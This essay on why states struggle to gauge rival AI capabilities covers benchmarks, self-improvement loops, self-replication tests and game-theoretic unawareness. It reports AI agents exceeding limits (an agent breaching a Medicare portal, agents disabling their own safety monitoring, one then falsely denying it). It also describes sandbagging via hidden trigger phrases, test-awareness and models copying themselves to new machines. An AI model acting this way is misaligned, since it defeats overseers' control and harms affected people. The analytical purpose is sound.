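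Developers also struggle to interpret their own measurements. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Indices of the models' capabilities have not sped up to match. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet agree on what the difference means.

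Some developers may make their models score badly on purpose. A developer could train the public version of a model to fail certain questions unless the user types a secret phrase. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) suggests that China might understate its progress to avoid provoking sabotage. Kaplan argues that a company can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. They do pay for ability, so a company that wants to look less capable has to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. This gives commercial developers some reason not to understate their models' ability, but it doesn't apply to military laboratories, which have no customers.

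A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's safety audits, Fable 5.2 showed more awareness of being tested than the three other new Claude models. This gives testers another reason to doubt a low score, though it isn't evidence that Fable 5.2 hid any skills, since the audits were designed to detect misbehaviour.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, also stop being able to rank strong models once they all score close to 100 per cent. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks reach this point within a few years or even months. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of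 METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit.

Combining many tests helps, but it doesn't give a reliable alarm for a sudden breakthrough. When Ho and colleagues doubled the speed of progress in simulated data, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. When they left the speed unchanged, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. A government that acted on such alarms would often be reacting to an acceleration that hadn't happened.

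### What governments know about their own companies

A government should know more about its own companies' models than a foreign rival does, though probably less than the companies themselves. The US government sees at least some models before their public release. AFP's *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026) reports that the Trump administration delayed the release of top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026 because it feared they would help hackers. Models used only inside a company are harder for the government to learn about. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators test such models with access similar to an employee's, but these evaluators are not government officials.

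Beijing has more formal power over its companies. The Cipher Brief's interviewees describe Alibaba and Tencent as working under significant state oversight, but the right to demand a model is of limited use without people who can test it well. News Anyway reports that after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's head of strategy, Dean Ball, said he was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish models this good. Outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese officials judged the risk acceptable or did not know how capable the model was.

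### From ability to military use

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of three to six months in AI means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes stall after the prototype, before troops trust them. The programmes need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to equipment not designed for AI.

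Soldiers also can't use some of the best models where they need them. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides access only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build its models into weapons or sensors, and in a war an enemy would try to cut the connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but it is at an early stage. Smaller models that run on local equipment are one possible answer, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes work on a technique that can produce them.

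Political disputes can also cut an army off from its country's best models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract. It later refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese analyst who judged the strength of American forces by the test scores of Anthropic's model, Claude, would have missed this dispute.

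Armed forces can absorb new AI more easily in some kinds of work than in others. A unit that breaks into computer networks already works in software and could probably use a new model within days. An air defence crew would need new equipment, training and rules. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal in cyber operations but very little in a tank battle.

The Cipher Brief contrasts American delays with a Chinese system that can put its technology companies to work for the military at once. This contrast is probably too simple, because old equipment and poor data trouble any large army. One documented Chinese military use of DeepSeek is in health care, which is weak evidence about combat. Estes argues more convincingly that once both sides have good enough models, the advantage goes to the one that deploys them faster and has better operational data, neither of which benchmark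 scores measure.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading AI developers, according to a Cipher Brief article quoted in AI Frontiers. The article inferred that US intelligence had given no warning. Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so anyone who judged Chinese models by the country's chip supply would have expected less of DeepSeek.

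AI Frontiers concludes that governments should watch algorithms, architectures and efficient use of data as closely as they watch hardware. DeepSeek's engineers did make real advances, but the famous training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. The figure comes from a paper on V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and according to the agencies' advisory of September 2026, it also leaves out the true cost of data that the company obtained by distilling American models. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted American chips. Many observers thus underestimated DeepSeek's abilities before the release and the resources it had used afterwards. Almost two years later, outsiders still can't say how much of R1's performance came from better engineering and how much from distillation or restricted chips.

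Kimi K3 provoked a similar reaction in July 2026, although outsiders could examine it much sooner. Moonshot AI published the weights about ten days after the launch and said from the start that K3 trailed the best American models overall. Many people reacted before the tests were done. Within a day K3 had topped a leaderboard for one kind of coding, though the organisation behind that leaderboard ranked it only ninth for text, and AFP found commentators predicting another "DeepSeek moment". News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reported that David Sacks called the release "concerning" and warned that American regulation was "how you lose the AI race". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

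Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that by 24 July the administration was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. The charge made K3 weaker evidence of China's independent ability, but it did not reduce what a user could do with the model. The early alarm was mostly about how quickly China would improve next, which no test of K3 could have settled.

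### Is the gap clearer than Washington believes?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that American fears about China come more from anxiety than from missing information. Qian writes that general tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many Americans are still shocked by DeepSeek. They look for a hidden advantage and find it in China's talent, electricity or data, or in how widely people use its models.

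Qian disputes these supposed advantages. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI is limited by a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Raw data from surveillance or social media can't easily replace the specialised data that later stages of training need. In each case, Qian says, people mistake a resource for a useful capability or treat a few striking examples as typical.

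Much of this is persuasive, and the reception of Kimi K3 fits it. If nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough, measuring the lead more precisely won't reassure them. But Qian's evidence about what Americans believe comes partly from conversations on a trip to Washington, and the fear of a hidden advantage isn't baseless. DeepSeek surprised well-informed officials, and published scores exclude whatever Chinese laboratories have kept back. Qian's warning against confusing resources with capability also applies to those who feel safe because China is short of chips. ChinaTalk gives a better reason for confidence. It doubts that laboratories with little compute will find new methods faster than those with plenty, because more compute allows more experiments.

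Qian's argument about Washington would not reassure officials in Beijing, who can't download the best American models and know little about the unreleased ones. In November, the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and Fable 5.2 was larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 had been. Chinese officials learned this because Anthropic chose to publish the figures.

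## How do self-improving and self-replicating systems widen the uncertainty?

An accurate estimate of a rival's AI can be badly wrong a few months later. That happens with any technology that improves quickly, and analysts can allow for it if they know the pace. They may not know the pace of AI progress, because AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems, and this can change the pace. Programs that can set up running copies of themselves raise a separate problem, since the copies could spread to computers that their owner doesn't control and that nobody has counted.

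### The feedback loop

To improve a model, researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code, run an experiment, read the results and decide what to try next. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of this work. If they help produce a better model sooner, that model can take on more of the next round. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves people less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

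Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though some reserve the term for a loop that runs without people. American developers have not reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents could finish 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

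How much the loop speeds things up depends on whether better AI makes the next improvement easier faster than the remaining problems get harder. A simple growth law expresses this:

dA/dt = A^k

Here A is how good AI is at AI research, starting at 1, and t is time in years. The exponent k measures the returns. If k is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth slows down. If k is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every month, and if k is above 1, the percentage growth itself keeps rising. Solving the equation for three values of k gives these figures for A:

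| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | 56 |

After three months the highest figure is less than 3 per cent above the lowest. An observer who measured A at 1.65 after six months, with an error of 10 per cent either way, could not rule out any of the three curves. Yet by the end of the second year the fastest curve is 14 times as high as the slowest. With k = 1.4 the equation gives an infinite value after two and a half years. A real system would reach some limit first, so the law is useful only for showing how little an observer can learn from early data. The blogger thezvi likewise warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can become dramatic differences in when things happen.

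The size of a lead is just as hard to estimate. Suppose two states follow the same curve six months apart, which is close to the published gap between the United States and China. When the leader is six months in, its AI is between 1.6 and 1.7 times as good as the follower's on any of the three curves. When the leader is two years in, its AI is 1.3 times as good if k is 0.5 and 5.7 times as good if k is 1.4. An analyst who measures the gap in months would miss this difference, because the gap is six months in every case.

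The value of k therefore matters a great deal to people who worry about a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that anyone who expects an "intelligence explosion" will think such an advantage is close once AI can substantially accelerate AI research. Someone who expects diminishing returns can conclude from the same data that a lead will shrink.

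### What the developers themselves know

Nobody has measured k, and even the companies running the loop are unsure how strong it is. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let four METR researchers spend 11 weeks inside the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, while the true increase in pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

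An outsider can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to keep it from other developers. Even a spy who obtained the full version would struggle to interpret it, because much of that evidence is ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

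The result also surprised researchers who study the question. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

OpenAI's figures make the picture less clear. Cotra and Denain calculated that its pretraining loss fell about seven times faster in 2026, whereas standard scaling laws, which predict that loss from the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slower fall. But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Two leading companies sped up in the same year, apparently for different reasons. They measured different things, so their accounts may be compatible. But an analyst who wants to know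 whether a Chinese laboratory is about to speed up doesn't know which account to use as a guide.

The loss figures may also be less reliable than they look. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. Other companies have published little that would help. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Microsoft has released a figure for its MAI-2 Base model, and it is close to the one for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two can be compared only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way, so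 no government could make that comparison for a rival's secret model.

### Sudden jumps

Steady improvement in a model can suddenly change what it can do. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks deep-learning research could change just as abruptly, and writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects further abilities to appear as the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

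The UK's AISI found a comparable jump in hacking. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April.

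AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and no defenders responding, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the success rate rose from zero to 100% between one generation of models and the next.

For example, suppose an intrusion takes 50 steps, each of which must work at the first attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the intrusion about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed three times in five. Analysts who tracked only completed intrusions would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump. Those who tracked single steps would see moderate progress and might not realise how much it raised the chance of completing an intrusion. A state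 can't track either measure for a rival's secret models.

Forecasts have given little warning of such changes. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, missed by about as much as the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed 100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

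Todd's results suggest that an intelligence agency relying on good general forecasters would probably have underestimated AI too. Raising every estimate to correct for this would be risky, because company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the same period. A state that takes a rival company's promises at face value would make the same mistake as those leaders.

### How quickly an estimate goes stale

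The best-known measure of the pace of AI is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

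At that rate, an estimate that was right six months ago is now too low by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, and one that was right a year ago is too low by a factor of about 10. US intelligence agencies publish their threat assessment once a year. If the March 2026 edition had given a time horizon for the best models, that figure would have been less than a fifth of the true one by December.

These factors describe only the length of a task, and most of METR's tasks involve software. A model that can handle a 30-hour programming job doesn't make an army ten times as strong as a model that can handle a three-hour job would.

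The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put the correction factor for a year-old estimate between 8 and 13. However, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of how long people take were off by as much as one person's time differs from another's. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

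In principle, an analyst could update an old estimate by multiplying it by the growth METR's trend implies, but that trend describes the best publicly available models, nearly all of which are American. A Chinese laboratory might be improving faster or more slowly, or have a better model that it hasn't released. A fixed doubling time is also accurate only if growth is steady, as in the curve with k = 1. The correction will be too small if the loop is strengthening and too large if returns are diminishing.

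Even the base figure, METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, may be misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the American technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that agents there manage only much shorter tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents finished just under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, whereas the best public models succeeded half the time on METR tasks of up to 27 hours, roughly 7 to 13 times as long. Naam also finds that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

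The best measure for a government depends on what it is worried about. Naam's evidence is probably the better guide to a rival's pace of research, or its use of AI in planning and logistics. METR's tasks are a closer match for hacking, because an intruder can easily tell whether an attack has worked.

### Could the loop stall?

Many researchers doubt that AI's help with research will lead to runaway growth. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but name *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2025), as one of the strongest arguments against it. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find and that a process limited by several inputs can't run faster than the scarcest one allows. In terms of the growth law, he expects k to be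 low.

The scarcest input to AI research may be the compute for experiments. Even if a model writes code in seconds, the training run that tests the code still takes time. METR's figures from Anthropic are quite consistent with such a limit. Employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the pace of progress had only doubled. Suppose experiments that AI can't shorten take up half the time each advance needs without AI. Doing everything else 12 times faster would then cut the total time to 54 per cent of what it was, and research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast assistants would only double the speed, so on these assumptions Anthropic would already be close to the limit.

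The figure of 12 came from informal polls and interviews, so part of the difference may be exaggeration. The figure of one half is also an assumption. The ceiling rises if AI also finds ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, which is what gains in algorithmic efficiency allow. METR said it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, thezvi notes, so outsiders cannot check this. The same doubling of pace could come from a self-improvement loop that is nearly exhausted or from one that is just starting.

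Another objection is that the acceleration covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison and could easily have missed a speed-up. METR gave models tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

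If choosing a research direction takes the same kind of judgement, people will remain a bottleneck and self-improvement will be slower than the coding results imply. This is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence within months. It is less reassuring about the near-term military balance, because breaking into networks is one of the tasks with checkable answers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. Rendall and colleagues report a similar view among sceptics, who point out that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

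Slow institutions make a sudden change in conventional forces less likely. A new design for a submarine sensor is no threat until someone has built and installed the sensor, and rivals may be able to watch that happen. Institutions delay changes in cyber units less, and AI could speed up some of the adaptation in military organisations. A state that counts on its rival's bureaucracy to slow things down therefore has to forecast how quickly the rival's organisations will adapt, and nobody has a tested way to do that.

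### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a running copy of itself without human help, perhaps on someone else's computers. A company that starts another copy of its model on its own servers is just using its product. To replicate, the system would need its own weights, a computer it could pay for or break into, and a way to keep the copy running there.

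Tests of these abilities have given very different results, mainly because they covered different parts of the chain. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two models whose weights anyone can download. They reported that Meta's model created a separate running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), they found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and could run on a personal computer.

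The Fudan team gave the models access to a computer that already held their weights, so the models did not have to steal a guarded file, find money or get past another organisation's security. The experiments are good evidence that even modest models can copy themselves once they have this kind of access, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could spread in the outside world.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, covers more of the chain. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test how well a model can obtain resources, get its weights out of a developer's systems, install itself on new machines and keep running there. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could, for example, rent computers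 from cloud providers, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving fast.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models had a success rate of about 60 per cent on its replication tests, up from 5 per cent in 2023. AISI still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where a model has to complete every step and avoid detection throughout.

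That judgement is a year old, and breaking into networks, one part of the chain, has become much easier since. The models that compromised AISI's simulated network in December 2026 could presumably gain access to many weaker networks. AISI was testing their ability to break in, so the result doesn't show that they could copy themselves to the machines and stay there, or that they would try to without instructions. But it makes the older results a poor guide to what the newest models could do.

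Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone who wanted to release a self-copying agent could download a model instead of stealing one. If the agent spread, knowing who developed the model would reveal very little about who released the agent.

### How many copies could there be?

Suppose 1,000 copies double in number every day and there is enough compute for one million. They would reach that limit on the tenth day. If they doubled every two days, they would reach the same limit in twenty days. Raising the limit to ten million copies would add only a little over three days at the daily rate. The time defenders have therefore depends on how fast the copies multiply, while usable compute determines how many they end up facing.

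Usable compute is much scarcer for a strong model than for a weak one. If each copy of a leading model occupied eight H100-class chips, a million copies would need eight million chips. That is more than the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to all of China. An agent that seized 1 per cent of that total would have room for fewer than 6,000 copies. A model as small as the one in the Fudan study could run on far more machines, but each copy could do much less.

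Defenders also remove copies. If the copies double each day and defenders then shut down more than half of them each day, the number falls. To do this, defenders would have to find the copies, and the owners of infected machines in many countries would have to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues note that the ability to copy themselves could make AIs far more numerous than human beings. How well a rival can judge a state's strength then depends on where the copies run. While a state's AI stays in its own data centres, the number of chips it has limits how many copies can work at once, and rough estimates of that number exist. If copies can take over computers in other countries, that limit no longer holds, and even the state that released them may not know how many there are.

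### Attack, accident or runaway agent?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

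Australia is an ally of the United States, so nobody there had much reason to suspect an American attack. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's agent in its health records would have more reason to suspect US intelligence. But a criminal might have rented the agent, or the agent might have ignored the limits on an ordinary task. If the agent could replicate, it might also be a copy that nobody controlled any more.

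Investigators usually attribute a hack by comparing the intruder's servers, tools and habits with those in earlier cases. These clues are weaker when the intruder is an AI agent. Agents built on the same model may behave similarly no matter who instructs them, and traffic from a cloud provider's servers doesn't identify the customer. The agent's instructions would be better evidence, but they are in the records of the company or person who ran it. In the Medicare case, an American company held those records. Officials in Beijing would have little reason to trust what such a company told them during a crisis. If someone had run a downloaded model on private servers, there might be no company to ask.

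The records may also be incomplete. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but had no satisfying explanation. If a developer with full access to its own systems can't tell why an agent acted as it did, a foreign victim has little chance of working out whether anyone intended the result.

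Such accidents are no longer rare. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by the middle of October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Each real accident makes it more plausible for a government to blame a runaway agent for an attack the government ordered. It also gives victims a reason to doubt the same explanation when it is true, unless the government can produce records they are willing to believe.

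## How can a state prepare for capabilities nobody has thought of?

A planner who knows only that China has between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents can still check whether a plan works at both ends of that range. New evidence will narrow the range, and the planner knows what kind to ask for. None of this helps against a capability that nobody has imagined. Widening the range to ten million chips wouldn't account for a new kind of weapon, because the range covers only the number of chips, which the planner already knew to ask about. Analysts who saw a sign of such a weapon would probably mistake it for something they already knew about.

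### Why standard models of knowledge leave out unawareness

Economists and game theorists usually describe knowledge with a state space, which is a list of all the ways the world might be. A person knows a fact if it is true in every state that the person considers possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) showed that this framework can represent ignorance but not real unawareness.

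They illustrate the problem with Sherlock Holmes and Watson. Either a man broke into the house last night, or a strange dog did, or nobody did. The house dog would have barked at a man, and the cat would have howled at a dog. Neither made a sound, so Holmes works out that nobody came. Watson doesn't think about the silence, so he still considers all three possible. He doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he still considers it possible that the dog barked and he knew. Watson has considered a burglar possible all along, so he isn't unaware of one, even though his ignorance looks like unawareness. The model even implies that he is aware of being unaware of the burglar, which makes no sense.

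To show that the trouble is general, Dekel and colleagues set three conditions that any sensible account of unawareness should meet:

- Someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of some specific thing.
- Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose a government is unaware of a certain weapon. Then it is also unaware of its own unawareness, so it doesn't know the statement "this government does not know that it is unaware of the weapon." But nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, so the statement is true in every state of the world the model lists. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. The government would have to both know the statement and not know it, so it can't be unaware of the weapon. The model still fails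 if it assumes only that people recognise obvious truths about the things they are aware of, because then someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The modeller lists the possible states of the world and assumes that the people in the model understand the whole list. Logicians have since found that slightly weakening one of the assumptions avoids the result. But a war game in which both teams work from the organiser's list of possible moves still can't show what happens when one team meets a move it had never conceived of.

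*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single list with many lists, ordered by how much each can describe. A player who has never thought of a lawsuit sees a list without lawsuits, so "there will be a lawsuit" is neither true nor false on that list. Different players can see different lists, and a player with a richer list can reason about what a player with a poorer one sees.

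In their example, the owner of a firm worth 100 Taler knows it might face a lawsuit but hasn't thought of an invention that would raise its value. A potential buyer has thought of the invention but not the lawsuit. The owner thinks the firm is worth at most 100, and the buyer thinks it is worth at least 100, so both are glad to trade at that price. In standard theory, rational people don't trade on differences in information alone, because each would consider what the other's willingness to trade reveals. Here they trade even though neither has reasoned badly, because each hasn't thought of something the other has.

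### A game with a missing column

Suppose state B has to protect its military command network from state A. B's planners can imagine A breaking into the network or tampering with equipment before delivery. A has also found a third method, X, which makes the network unreliable without a break-in or tampering. B's planners have no concept of X. The numbers are invented and show B's losses.

| B's choice | A breaks in | A tampers with equipment | A uses X |
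|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on guarding the network | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Divide the money between network and equipment | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Keep a slow manual system as a fallback | 4 | 4 | 5 |

B sees only the first two columns of losses. Dividing the money limits the loss to 2, whereas guarding only the network risks a loss of 6. B would lose twice as much with the fallback as by dividing the money, whichever attack A chooses, so B's planners reject the fallback as a waste.

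Checking the figures B can see would not change its conclusion. Even if every one of them were wrong by 30 per cent, in the direction least favourable to its plan, B would lose at most 2.6 by dividing the money and at least 2.8 by using the fallback. Its plan is the best one for the game it believes it is playing. But A can see the whole table and predict what B will do, so A uses X and B loses 20. If B had seen the third column, it would have kept the fallback and lost 5.

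### Suspecting that the list is incomplete

B's planners might still suspect that they had missed something. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that a person can know they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. They mention a doctor fifty years earlier who had not foreseen AIDS. That doctor could have expected new diseases, since they had always appeared, but could not have ordered a test for AIDS.

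A government is in a similar position. It can check how often old lists of threats missed something important and add a column headed "something else" to its current list, but it can't fill in that column with any confidence. B's planners could at most note that the manual system doesn't depend on the network, so it would probably do better than the other two choices against any surprise involving the network.

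A government can add new capabilities to the list only by searching for them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that the United States must search on a large scale. It argues that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, so the only way to find out is to try. That is probably right, but a search would not guarantee a complete list, because a rival's agents might look somewhere else. A government that discovers a new weapon this way also has to keep it secret.

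### Where the surprises might come from

AI makes it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that six mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new methods of factoring large numbers in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Almost all of these methods will fail, but a single one that works would break some codes. This approach works only where a computer can easily check the answer, as it can with codes and the design of some explosives.

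AI can also combine ideas from fields whose experts never meet, because one model can be trained on both. Generous and colleagues cite research on new materials which found that discovery slowed by more than half on average when the people who held the necessary ideas were several contacts apart. In some cases the delay was more than ten years.

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues asked whether AI would make significant scientific discoveries in a data centre "with minimal observability". Major military research has usually needed many scientists and a lot of money, which rivals could watch for. They warn that if AI can do the work, traditional warning signs will become less useful and strategic surprise will become more likely.

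Pruet and colleagues use GCHQ's secret discovery of public-key cryptography as an example of knowledge that someone can find by thought alone. James Ellis had the idea at the agency in 1970, and GCHQ needed no factory or test site that a satellite could have photographed. Others can also discover such a secret without stealing it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their own version in 1976 without knowing about Ellis's, and Pruet and colleagues expect that a good enough AI could likewise rediscover a state's technical secrets by itself.

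OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 suggest how little compute a discovery can take. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company gave one internal model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. It published 722 manuscripts and later withdrew three. The model used an average of three hours' worth of compute for each solution it found. No outside observer could distinguish this work from a data centre's other work. Training the model takes far more compute, and rivals may be able to see the site where it happens, but they can't see which questions the developer asks the model afterwards.

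Codebreaking and hacking are probably the most likely sources of surprise, because a new method for breaking codes, unlike a new sensor or missile, requires almost no construction that rivals might notice.

### The Fourier transform and other broken limits

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound or a radar echo, into its frequencies. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the fast method Cooley and Tukey published in 1965 takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. That remained the benchmark for six decades, and nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary. In early October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs slightly fewer operations. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, the minimum is about N times the square root of log N, and a computer has checked the proof.

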